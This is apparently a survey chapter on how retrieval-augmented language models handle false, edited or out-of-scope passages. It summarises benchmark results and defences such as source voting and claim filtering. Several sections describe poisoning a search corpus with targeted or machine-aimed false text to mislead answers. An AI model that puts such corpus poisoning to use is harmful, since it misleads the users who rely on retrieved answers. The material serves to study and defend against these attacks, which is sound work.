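Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, then tested it on passages edited to contain a substitute answer. The model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, or up to 75% when trained on the news questions instead.

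Models followed their memory instead of the passage mainly on familiar questions. In the Natural Questions development set, the ratio was 27.1% for questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The passages used in training mattered too. When the researchers trained T5 on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, the ratio went up. This makes sense because when a training passage lacks the answer, the model can only reduce its errors by memorising.

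When the program replaced a date or number with a word or name, T5 returned the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. These type swaps suggest that memory helped filter out some false answers.

Longpre and colleagues considered repeating old answers a failure, since a system that ignores its passages can't keep up with changing facts. To fix this, they added passages with corpus substitutions to the training data, increasing it by about a quarter. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model also became better at using unedited passages, with EM rising from 32.9 to 40.0 on development questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4 to 25.8 on the news questions. But the same training rewards a model for answering that the US fought Taiwan when a passage says so, which is a drawback if the system might retrieve false text.

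### Coherent false passages

A swapped name often leaves traces of the truth around it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered that the capital was Washington D.C. To find out whether such clumsy editing explained the models' resistance, Xie and colleagues had a language model write the false passages from scratch:

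1. The model under test answers a question from memory and writes a paragraph of supporting background.
2. A program changes the answer to another of the same type, or reverses it if the question is true-or-false. ChatGPT then writes a passage in support of the new answer. One such passage makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's official website and places the royal palace there.
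3. A separate model checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. The model under test answers again with its own paragraph in front of it. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the memory was not firm.
5. The model reads the opposing passage and chooses between its remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

Eight language models were tested on PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the database Wikidata, and on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several facts. When names in a passage were swapped, the models often kept their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Larger models did so more than smaller ones from the same family, as with T5.

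Most of this resistance disappeared with the written passages. When the models read two passages that both supported the new answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2, the highest of the eight models. On StrategyQA the ratio varied more, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

Xie and colleagues conclude that models readily accept outside evidence if it is coherent. That is probably right, but their instructions also told the models to answer from the passage. The sentence about London is also weak evidence for London, since everything else in it points to Washington. Some of the models' apparent reliance on memory may just be a sensible reading of a contradictory text.

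The low ratios also don't mean that the models gave up a correct answer each time. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and GPT-4 got 48.7% of PopQA wrong this way. One model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, but the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so following the passage improved the answer.

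Later benchmarks repeat the design on a larger scale. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains about 7.5 million claims with supporting passages, and 553,117 questions. It tests twelve models on questions that each could answer correctly. When given only a conflicting passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%, and for Llama 2 70B it was 9.45% on plain misinformation. When a second passage supported the truth, larger models relied less on memory than smaller ones, the reverse of the trend in T5. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MisBench, which has over 10 million pieces of misinformation. It reports that conflict with a model's knowledge and the style of the text both affect how models respond.

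### How often a false passage displaces a correct answer

Measuring the harm requires separating the questions a model can answer alone from those it can't. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and each model answered them first without the page and then with it.

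The researchers changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names slightly, significantly or comically. For example, a slight change turns Bob Green into Rob Greene, and a comical one turns him into Blob Lawnface.

These are the results for cases in which the model was right on its own and the page was wrong:

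| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", but this is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The table also shows a difference that the memorization ratio misses because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 have almost the same ratio (0.28 and 0.27), but Llama 3 gave such answers about twice as often.

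A model could get a perfect score on this test by ignoring every page, so Wu and colleagues also looked at cases in which the page was right and the model's own answer was wrong. Claude Opus used the page in 90.1% of them and GPT-4o in 90.3%. Claude Opus was better than GPT-4o at rejecting false pages and about as good at accepting correct ones.

Elsewhere the paper gives a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the figures in the table, apparently because they are shares of all cases, including those in which only the page was right.

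Models adopted a false value less often when it was further from the truth. For example, the source lists a maximum daily dose of 30 mg for olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, but GPT-4o incorrectly answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 45 mg when the page was altered to list that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the page listed 3 mg or 300 mg.

Models also adopted the page's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues used this to correct the model's choice between its answers with and without the page. They ranked its confidence in each answer against its confidence in other answers given under the same condition, with or without the page, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% of all cases, but it also wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

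### Altered passages that still contain the right answer

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it "context compliance" when the passage determines the answer despite conflicting with the model's knowledge. They took 2,250 examples from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter the passages by swapping an entity, shifting a date, or adding a contradiction or distracting evidence.

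Gemini scored 84.9% with the clean passages and 63.0% with the altered ones, a drop of 21.9 points. It scored only 44.7% without any passage, so the altered passages helped it on average. If they had supported only false answers, one would expect a score below 44.7%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many alterations left other evidence for the right answer in place, so the 63.0% partly measures how well Gemini found that evidence.

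They also ran a much harsher test with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. The passage stated the misconception, and Gemini's accuracy was 15.0%. There was no closed-book score for comparison, so it is unclear how many Gemini would have got right without the passage. The wrong answers could also include refusals and vague replies.

Chen and colleagues then tried a five-step prompt that asks the model to state the passage's answer, state its own, compare them, identify the claim that causes any conflict, and decide. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1% with altered passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.2% with clean ones. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies was about 72% for both the earlier prompt and the five-step prompt. With a plain instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts, accuracy with altered passages was 73.5%, so much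 of the gain was possible without the five steps.

Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered passages with no special prompt. They may be more robust than Gemini, or the alterations may have worked best against Gemini because Gemini wrote them.

### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Few published tests of this kind cover models released in 2026. Two studies from November 2026 come closest, and one is mainly about the effect of instructions.

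*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage that supports the right answer, one that supports a false answer and one that contains no answer. The "Baseline" prompt tells the model that the passage may be incorrect and that it should give the answer it believes if there is a conflict. The "Verify" prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain.

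For the 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, the results were:

| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
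| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The Verify prompt, which asks models to check the passage, made them more likely to follow a false one. The check covers relevance and internal consistency, and a well-written false passage passes both. The prompt also makes the passage the main source, so nothing leads a model to answer from memory if it detects no problem. When the passage was true, Verify made the models abstain more often.

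These shares include questions that a model couldn't answer even without the passage. Lai and Huang's figures imply that, under Baseline, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on about 63% of the questions it could answer without the passage, and Llama 4 Maverick did so on about 70% of the questions it could answer. Both models were allowed to ignore the passage.

With a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers that it had given under Baseline but replaced with the false answer under Verify. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline. Such a prompt is less useful for questions about events after the training cutoff, because the models could answer at most 10% of them on their own. Baseline adoption rates for these questions ranged from 71.6% to 94.1%, mostly because the models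 didn't know the correct answer.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage, so each false passage contradicted an answer that all five models could reliably give from memory. They took some passages from Xie and colleagues' PopQA data and some from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict common sense, and generated others from exam questions in psychology, economics and health.

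The models usually chose the false answer on every dataset except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The FaithEval exception fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models resist large distortions better than small ones. The samples were small, with at most 50 questions per dataset before filtering, and the prompt did not warn that the passage might be wrong.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models told the user about the conflict. The models did so in only about a third of responses, and in those they usually kept the right answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models (DeepSeek and Qwen) mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the answer would often miss it.

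In a second experiment, the models received a task instead of a question. One task was to update an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds using a document that recommends the wrong procedure. The models rarely failed to flag a conflict when the document was less plausible, but only about 25% of responses flagged one for the most plausible documents. The same five models rated the documents' plausibility, and a doctor might rank the documents differently.

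## What happens when false passages sit among true ones?

A few false passages in a very large collection can greatly reduce a system's accuracy, because the system reads only the passages that its retriever ranks highest. In two sets of experiments described below, false text made up from less than 0.01% to 4% of the collection, and EM fell by 0% to 87%. The drop depended much more on how closely the false text matched the questions than on how much of it there was.

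The tests in the previous section hand the false passage straight to the model. In a system that searches, two things must go wrong before a false passage produces a misled answer: the retriever has to return it, and the reader has to follow it. Roughly,

share of misled answers = share of questions with a false passage retrieved × share of those in which the reader follows it

If the retriever returns a false passage for 40% of questions and the reader follows it in a quarter of those cases, 10% of all answers are based on a false passage. Single-passage tests supply a false passage with every question, so they measure only how often the reader follows it. False passages can also do harm when the reader ignores them, because if the retriever passes on five results, each false one takes a place that a true passage might have had.

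### False passages in a collection of one million

In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) started with a million Wikipedia paragraphs and added false versions of the ones behind SQuAD's development questions. Crowdworkers wrote some of the false versions and a language model wrote the rest. The retriever was BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, much as DrQA's retriever does. It passed the top five passages to one of five readers. A passage counts as misleading if it contains a made-up answer to the question. These are the results for the best reader, DeBERTa-V3, a later relative of BERT.

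| False passages added | Number | True passage in top 5 | Misleading passage in top 5 | Misleading passage ranked first | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.0% | | | 62.3 |
| By crowdworkers | 2,023 | 74.2% | 44.6% | 7.1% | 58.2 |
| By a model, changing phrases | 19,796 | 49.5% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 50.9 |
| By a model, changing names | 18,233 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 48.7 |
| All of the above | about 40,000 | 45.6% | 53.5% | 26.5% | 48.1 |
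| By a model, aimed at the test questions | 10,101 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 46.6% | 29.5 |

Averaged over the five readers, EM fell by 7.7% with the crowdworkers' passages and by 53.2% with the targeted ones. These are relative drops. For example, DeBERTa's EM fell from 62.3 to 29.5, a drop of 32.8 points, or 53% of the original score.

Adding all 40,000 untargeted passages lowered DeBERTa's score hardly more than adding the 18,233 with changed names. The targeted passages lowered it by far the most, though they made up only about 1% of the collection. The true passage stayed in the top five for about 46% of questions with either the targeted passages or the full untargeted set, so the extra 19 points lost with the targeted passages must come from the other passages the reader model received. An untargeted false passage often leaves the fact needed for the answer unchanged and can still supply the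 right answer. This probably explains how EM could reach 48.1 when the true passage was in the top five for only 45.6% of questions.

The crowdworkers' passages show the opposite pattern. The retriever returned a misleading one for 44.6% of questions, but exact match fell by only 4 points. The true passage was usually still among those retrieved, and the misleading one rarely ranked first.

A better retriever did not protect DeBERTa from false passages. With ColBERT-V2, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of question and passage, DeBERTa had an EM of 67.5 on the clean collection, 5 points higher than with BM25. With targeted passages in the collection, its EM was 28.9, slightly lower than with BM25. Pan and colleagues suggest that a retriever good at finding relevant text is also good at finding relevant false text.

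To test the readers alone, the researchers skipped the search and supplied the true paragraph with either three false versions of it or, for comparison, three unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. DeBERTa scored 87.3 EM with the unrelated paragraphs and 75.0 with the false versions, and RoBERTa scored 77.1 and 61.2. Crowdworkers fell from 86.6 to 69.1, a larger drop than DeBERTa's. When four versions of a paragraph disagree on a date, people have little besides prior knowledge to go on, so not all of the crowdworkers' errors should be attributed to carelessness.

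### One false document per question

All four researchers also worked on a follow-up, *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote the false text. They added one document for each of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions to a collection of 21 million passages. The added text made up at most about 0.02% of the total.

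They combined two retrievers with two readers. The retrievers were BM25 and DPR, which compares vectors. The readers were Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a version of T5 that read 100 passages at a time, and GPT-3.5, which read ten. The EM scores were:

| Text added | DPR and FiD | DPR and GPT-3.5 | BM25 and FiD | BM25 and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 28.2 |
| Background text with accidental errors | 47.4 | 35.1 | 39.3 | 28.3 |
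| New article supporting a false answer | 42.3 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| True article edited to support a false answer | 42.8 | 27.3 | 32.4 | 19.2 |
| Text meant to mislead machines, not people | 30.5 | 23.7 | 14.6 | 3.5 |

In the bottom row, the drop in EM depends heavily on the retriever. BM25 placed the text meant for machines in the top ten for 96.8% of questions, and DPR did so for 48.9%. With GPT-3.5 as the reader for both, EM fell by 87% with BM25 and by 36% with DPR.

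The size of the loss depends on the reader model as well as on how often the false passages are retrieved. DPR returned the edited articles more often than the text meant for machines (in the top ten for 67.1% of questions, against 48.9%), but GPT-3.5's scores fell more with the text meant for machines. The small losses in the second row are weak evidence of resistance to false text, because the text GPT-3.5 wrote for that test was meant to be accurate background and much of it may have been true.

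The researchers repeated the test with 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news. With DPR and FiD, the false text meant for machines lowered the score by 11.9 points on the news questions and 19.2 points on Natural Questions. The relative drop was larger on the news questions, at 50% against 39%, because the score without false text was just 23.6. The news questions also had less true text to compete with the false text. The top 100 passages contained the answer for 57.8% of the news questions and 82.7% of Natural Questions.

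Pan, Pan and colleagues varied the number of passages the reader was given and found that adding more made little difference to the effect of a false passage, and sometimes increased the relative drop in performance.

### Memory matters less when readers get many passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, help explain why. They first returned to Longpre and colleagues' finding that T5, trained and tested with one passage per question, often repeated its training answers. Chen, Zhang and Choi trained FiD with different numbers of passages and then replaced the answer in every passage it read. As in the earlier study, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. The results on Natural Questions were:

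| Passages per question | Answer present before the change | Original answer given | Substitute given | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

The number of passages per question in training accounted for most of the difference. A model trained with 100 passages and then given one had a ratio of 1.5%. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that T5 memorised more when its training passages often lacked the answer. A single passage lacked the answer about half the time, while a set of 100 nearly always contained it for the model to copy.

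T5's tendency to keep the original answer in single-passage tests partly reflects its training, and there is little reason to expect the same from a reader trained with a good retriever. However, the low ratios exclude answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, which made up 49% of answers with 20 passages.

Memory became important again when the passages gave different answers. Chen, Zhang and Choi replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it (about 17 in every 100 on Natural Questions). A model with no preference would choose each answer about equally often, but FiD gave the original answer to 52% of questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA the gap was wider, at 59% against 15%. The researchers conclude that the model uses its memory to break ties. Part of the gap may also exist because the substitutes were random names or dates that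 could look out of place. FiD favoured the original answer less when the substitute was more realistic.

The model also relied on very few passages. When the researchers altered the quarter of the answer passages that the retriever ranked highest, the model's answer changed on about 30% of questions, compared with 8% when they altered a random quarter. In another test, they altered every passage except the three to which FiD gave the most weight. FiD still gave the original answer to 69% of questions and the substitute to 12%, although most passages with an answer now supported the substitute. If a few passages determine the answer, adding lower-ranked ones won't offset a false passage near the top.

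FiD's confidence was an unreliable sign of false passages. On Natural Questions, the probability the model gave to the correct answer fell in only about half of the cases, whether the researchers had changed a quarter of the answer passages or all of them.

These results come from a T5 reader with 2022 retrieval, and Chen, Zhang and Choi expect models that know much more to rely more on memory. ClashEval's results fit this expectation, since Claude Opus kept its correct answer more often than it adopted the false one.

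### A false article at the top of the search results

Newer systems run their own searches and choose which results to open. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested six OpenAI models this way on an invented web of 15,476 articles. The people, companies and events don't exist, so a model can't use remembered facts about them to choose between conflicting claims. The researchers also removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching.

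In the altered condition, the first search returned one extra article in first place, with detailed false claims about the topic. The models could still search again and read anything else. A language model from another company marked the answers:

| Model | Ordinary results | False article in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

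The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost completely in both conditions.

GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the false article present (6.6) as without it (6.5), and the models' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. Their scores come from a small sample from one of the four invented worlds, but they show that the questions were answerable.

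The researchers put the false article in first place and did not try lower positions. The test therefore measures reader failure after the worst possible retrieval failure, but not how easily a false article could reach first place. The ordinary results also contained false claims, since 43% of the invented sites were designed to have low credibility. All six models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may check their sources more carefully.

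### Using agreement between sources as a defence

If false passages are a minority, a system can look for the answer most sources agree on. Pan, Pan and colleagues divided 50 retrieved passages into five groups, had GPT-3.5 answer from each group, and took the most common answer. On Natural Questions, this raised EM from 30.1 to 33.3 with the new false articles and from 23.7 to 29.0 with the text meant for machines. EM was 37.1 without false passages or voting, so voting recovered less than half of the loss. It also took five calls to the model instead of one. Warning the model that some passages might be misleading raised EM in one case, lowered it in another and had no effect in a third.

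*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares individual statements from the retrieved passages. Its program uses a small language model to judge which statements support or contradict each other, then removes those that conflict with the rest. If the remaining statements still contradict each other too much, or come from too few websites, the program discards the passages and has the main model answer from memory.

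Eletter and colleagues tested this on questions that call for long answers, with 20 passages per question. Their measure, F1@k, is unrelated to the word-overlap F1 used elsewhere. To compute it, a program splits each answer into claims and checks them against evidence. The scores below are averages over four datasets.

| Model | No passages | All true | Half false | Half false, with MIRAGE | All false | All false, with MIRAGE |
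|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

When ten of the 20 passages were false, all three models did worse than with no passages.

MIRAGE recovered most of the lost performance. When all the passages were false, it did so by discarding them, which works as long as the model knows the subject, so it would have been much less useful on Shah and Ozgur's invented web. The false passages were also fairly easy to detect, because a language model had altered each one separately and they were unlikely to agree with each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their program could rate false claims as trustworthy if several sources repeated them.

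### When a question has more than one right answer

Choosing the answer that most sources agree on works poorly when sources disagree for legitimate reasons. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born could mean the basketball player (1963) or the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan (1956). A system that keeps only the most common answer would omit the computer scientist's birth year.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. The model receives about 5.5 documents per question. On average, 3.8 support a valid answer, and the rest are false or irrelevant. For the Jordan question, one false document gives the year 1998.

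A single gold answer can't score this task properly. If the gold answer is "1963", the usual scores rank the possible replies in the wrong order:

| Reply | EM | F1 | RAMDocs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1963 and 1956 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1963, 1956 and 1998 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1956 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "1956" to the list of gold answers would make EM accept either year alone, but EM would still reject a reply that gives both. The RAMDocs paper uses the same name, exact match, for a stricter rule, under which a reply is correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

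Under this rule, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest among the models that simply received all the documents, at 32.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B scored 20.6%. The researchers also gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate for up to three rounds. This raised Llama's score to only 34.4%.

The rule gives no partial credit, so a low score could come from missing a valid answer or from repeating a false one. Two further tests with Llama separate these errors. In the first, all documents were true, but one valid answer had a single supporting document while the other had up to three. As the imbalance grew, the score with all documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%. In the second, each valid answer had one supporting document, and the score fell by 46% when the researchers added between one and three false documents. Repeating false answers was the bigger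 problem, but a system that settled every conflict by majority would miss more valid answers.

RAMDocs combines real web text with artificial errors, but conflicts are also common in ordinary search results. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can bring up conflicting pages on Google. A system then has to work out which source is right.

A system can also tell the user that its sources disagree. *Consensus or Conflict?* introduces a benchmark, NatConfQA, which is built from fact-checking data and tests part of this ability. A model must find all the valid answers and identify which pairs contradict each other.

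## Does true text about the wrong year, place or person mislead too?

Yes, but less often than false text does, and mainly when no other passage answers the question. MisleadQA (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with six open-weight language models, counting only questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. A true passage about the wrong year, place or person led the models to a particular wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and a false passage led them to it 75.4% of the time. When the models were also given the correct passage, these rates fell to 0.9% for the true passage and 21.0% for the false one.

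Each MisleadQA question specifies the year, place or person, so it has only one right answer, unlike the question about when Michael Jordan was born.

### One question, three passages

One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. As in the California example, both misleading passages contain the same wrong answer, which Wang and colleagues call the lure. Here the lure is $5.15. The out-of-scope passage correctly gives it as the wage on 1 January 1998, while the false passage gives it as the wage on 1 January 1997. The model chooses between $4.25, $5.15, two rates from other years, and "Insufficient information".

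MisleadQA keeps the question, the options and the lure the same, and in the Nebraska example the two misleading passages differ only in the date. If the false passage had instead given a rate of $50, models might have resisted it just because the number was absurd, since ClashEval found that they tend to reject large distortions. But changing the date changes both whether the passage is true and whether it applies to the question, so we can't tell from this test which of the two matters more. Wang and colleagues note that finding out would take a passage that is both false and out of scope.

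Of the 959 questions, 400 are about state minimum wages. Another 367 come from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on the date or place, such as who was prime minister of India on 10 February 2012. The remaining 192 come from AmbigDocs, which covers different things with the same name. One of these asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, and its out-of-scope passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County. Distractors mislead models more when they share words with the question, so the researchers also checked that the out-of-scope passages shared no more words with the question than the other passages did.

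### The lure rate

The lure rate for a type of passage is the share of questions on which the model picks the lure, among those it answers correctly with no passage. If *B* is the set of those questions,

lure rate = lures chosen / number of questions in *B*

The residual lure rate measures what remains of the effect when the gold passage is present. It uses a slightly smaller set *A*, the questions in *B* that the model also answers correctly with the gold passage alone. The model sees each question twice, once with the gold passage first and once with the misleading passage first:

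residual lure rate = lures chosen in both orders / (2 × number of questions in *A*)

For example, Qwen3-8B answered 388 of the 959 questions correctly without a passage. It picked the lure on 71 of them when it read the out-of-scope passage and on 247 when it read the false one, which gives lure rates of 18.3% and 63.7%. All but one of the 388 questions are also in *A*. On those 387, when it read both the gold and the false passage, it picked the lure on 4 questions with the gold passage first and on 110 with the false one first. Its residual lure rate for false passages, counting both orders, is therefore 114/774, or 14.7%.

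The lure rate measures only one kind of error. With the out-of-scope passage alone, the six models also abstained on 12.2% of the questions and chose another wrong option on 1.7%. In total, they failed to give the correct answer on about 43% of the questions they had got right without a passage.

### How much the models differed

The last two columns show the rates for the gold and false passages together, in each order:

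| Model | Out-of-scope alone | False alone | Gold and out-of-scope | Gold, then false | False, then gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 63.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.6% | 85.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 77.8% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4% | 77.9% | 0.6% | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8% | 76.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 30.3% |
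| Mean | 29.3% | 75.4% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

OLMo accounts for much of the out-of-scope effect. It followed out-of-scope passages almost as often as false ones. Without OLMo, the mean lure rate for out-of-scope passages is 20.6%.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the rest. A model that picks at random among the four substantive options gets a quarter of the questions right, and those questions then count as ones it can answer. The results by type of question suggest that this matters:

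| Questions | Correct with no passage | Lure rate, out-of-scope alone | Lure rate, false alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, wrong year | 44% | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| Minimum wage, wrong state | 39% | 31.0% | 99.6% |
| SituatedQA, wrong time | 49% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| SituatedQA, wrong place | 80% | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| AmbigDocs, wrong entity | 30% | 73.6% | 94.7% |

(The first column follows from the number of questions of each type that Wang and colleagues report for each model.)

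Lure rates were lowest for the questions that models answered best without a passage. On AmbigDocs, models did little better than chance without a passage, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses. It is reasonable to give up a guess after reading something relevant. Even an out-of-scope passage can be useful evidence to a model that isn't sure. For example, a state's minimum wage often stays the same from one year to the next.

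To remove many of the lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues asked 200 of the questions with the options in three different orders and kept only those that a model got right every time without a passage. This left 45 to 68 questions per model. Averaged over the three orders, the lure rate was 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and 57.9% for false ones. Without OLMo, the rates were 9.5% and 56.3%, so false passages misled the other models more than half of the time even on questions they reliably answered correctly without a passage.

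### Why the correct passage helps more against one than the other

When given both the gold and out-of-scope passages, the models answered correctly 98.8% of the time. The two passages don't contradict each other, so a model only has to find the one with the right date, place or name.

The gold and false passages do contradict each other, and nothing in them shows which is right, so a model can use only its memory to decide between them. Although the models had answered all of these questions correctly from memory, they chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the gold passage did.

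All six models showed this preference for the first passage. However, the prompt put the passages after the question, so the first passage was also nearest to the question, and the test can't distinguish whether order or nearness caused the preference. In either case, a search system that lists passages by rank could do more harm by putting a false passage above a true one than below it.

### Can models tell that a passage doesn't apply?

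In separate requests covering the same 200 questions, Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was about the same year, place or entity as the question. The models correctly accepted every gold passage and 96% of the false ones, but they rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages. Gemma rejected 194 of the 200 and Qwen3-14B rejected 179, while Llama rejected only 65.

Models sometimes followed an out-of-scope passage even when they had judged it not applicable. On questions they could answer without a passage, the lure rate was 66.1% where they had judged the passage applicable and 20.3% where they had judged it not applicable. OLMo raises the second figure a lot, with a rate of 62% compared with an average of about 12% for the other five models. The models judged and answered in separate requests, so they may have missed the mismatch while answering even if they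 recognised it when asked.

The researchers then told the models to use only passages that apply to the exact question, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable passages were insufficient or conflicting. These are the mean results before and after adding the instruction:

| Passages | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
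| False alone | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Gold alone | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Gold and false | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

With the out-of-scope passage alone, the lure rate fell by about half, but the models also stopped giving most of their correct answers, as the instruction required when no applicable passage was available. Five of the six models followed the instruction well, choosing the lure on 2.5% to 9.6% of the questions, but OLMo still chose it on 62.6%.

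The instruction did clearer harm when the gold passage was the only one. The models should have answered just as before, but accuracy fell by 7 points, mostly because the two smaller Qwen models dropped to 77.9% and 81.3%. When the gold and false passages conflicted, the models were supposed to abstain. They did so on anywhere from 7% of questions (Qwen3-32B) to 99% (Gemma).

All of these results come from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. They didn't test any large proprietary models. The passages were also unusually easy to check, since each contained a single claim and stated its date, place or entity explicitly. The mismatch might be harder to notice in longer documents.

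### Distraction without a matching wrong answer

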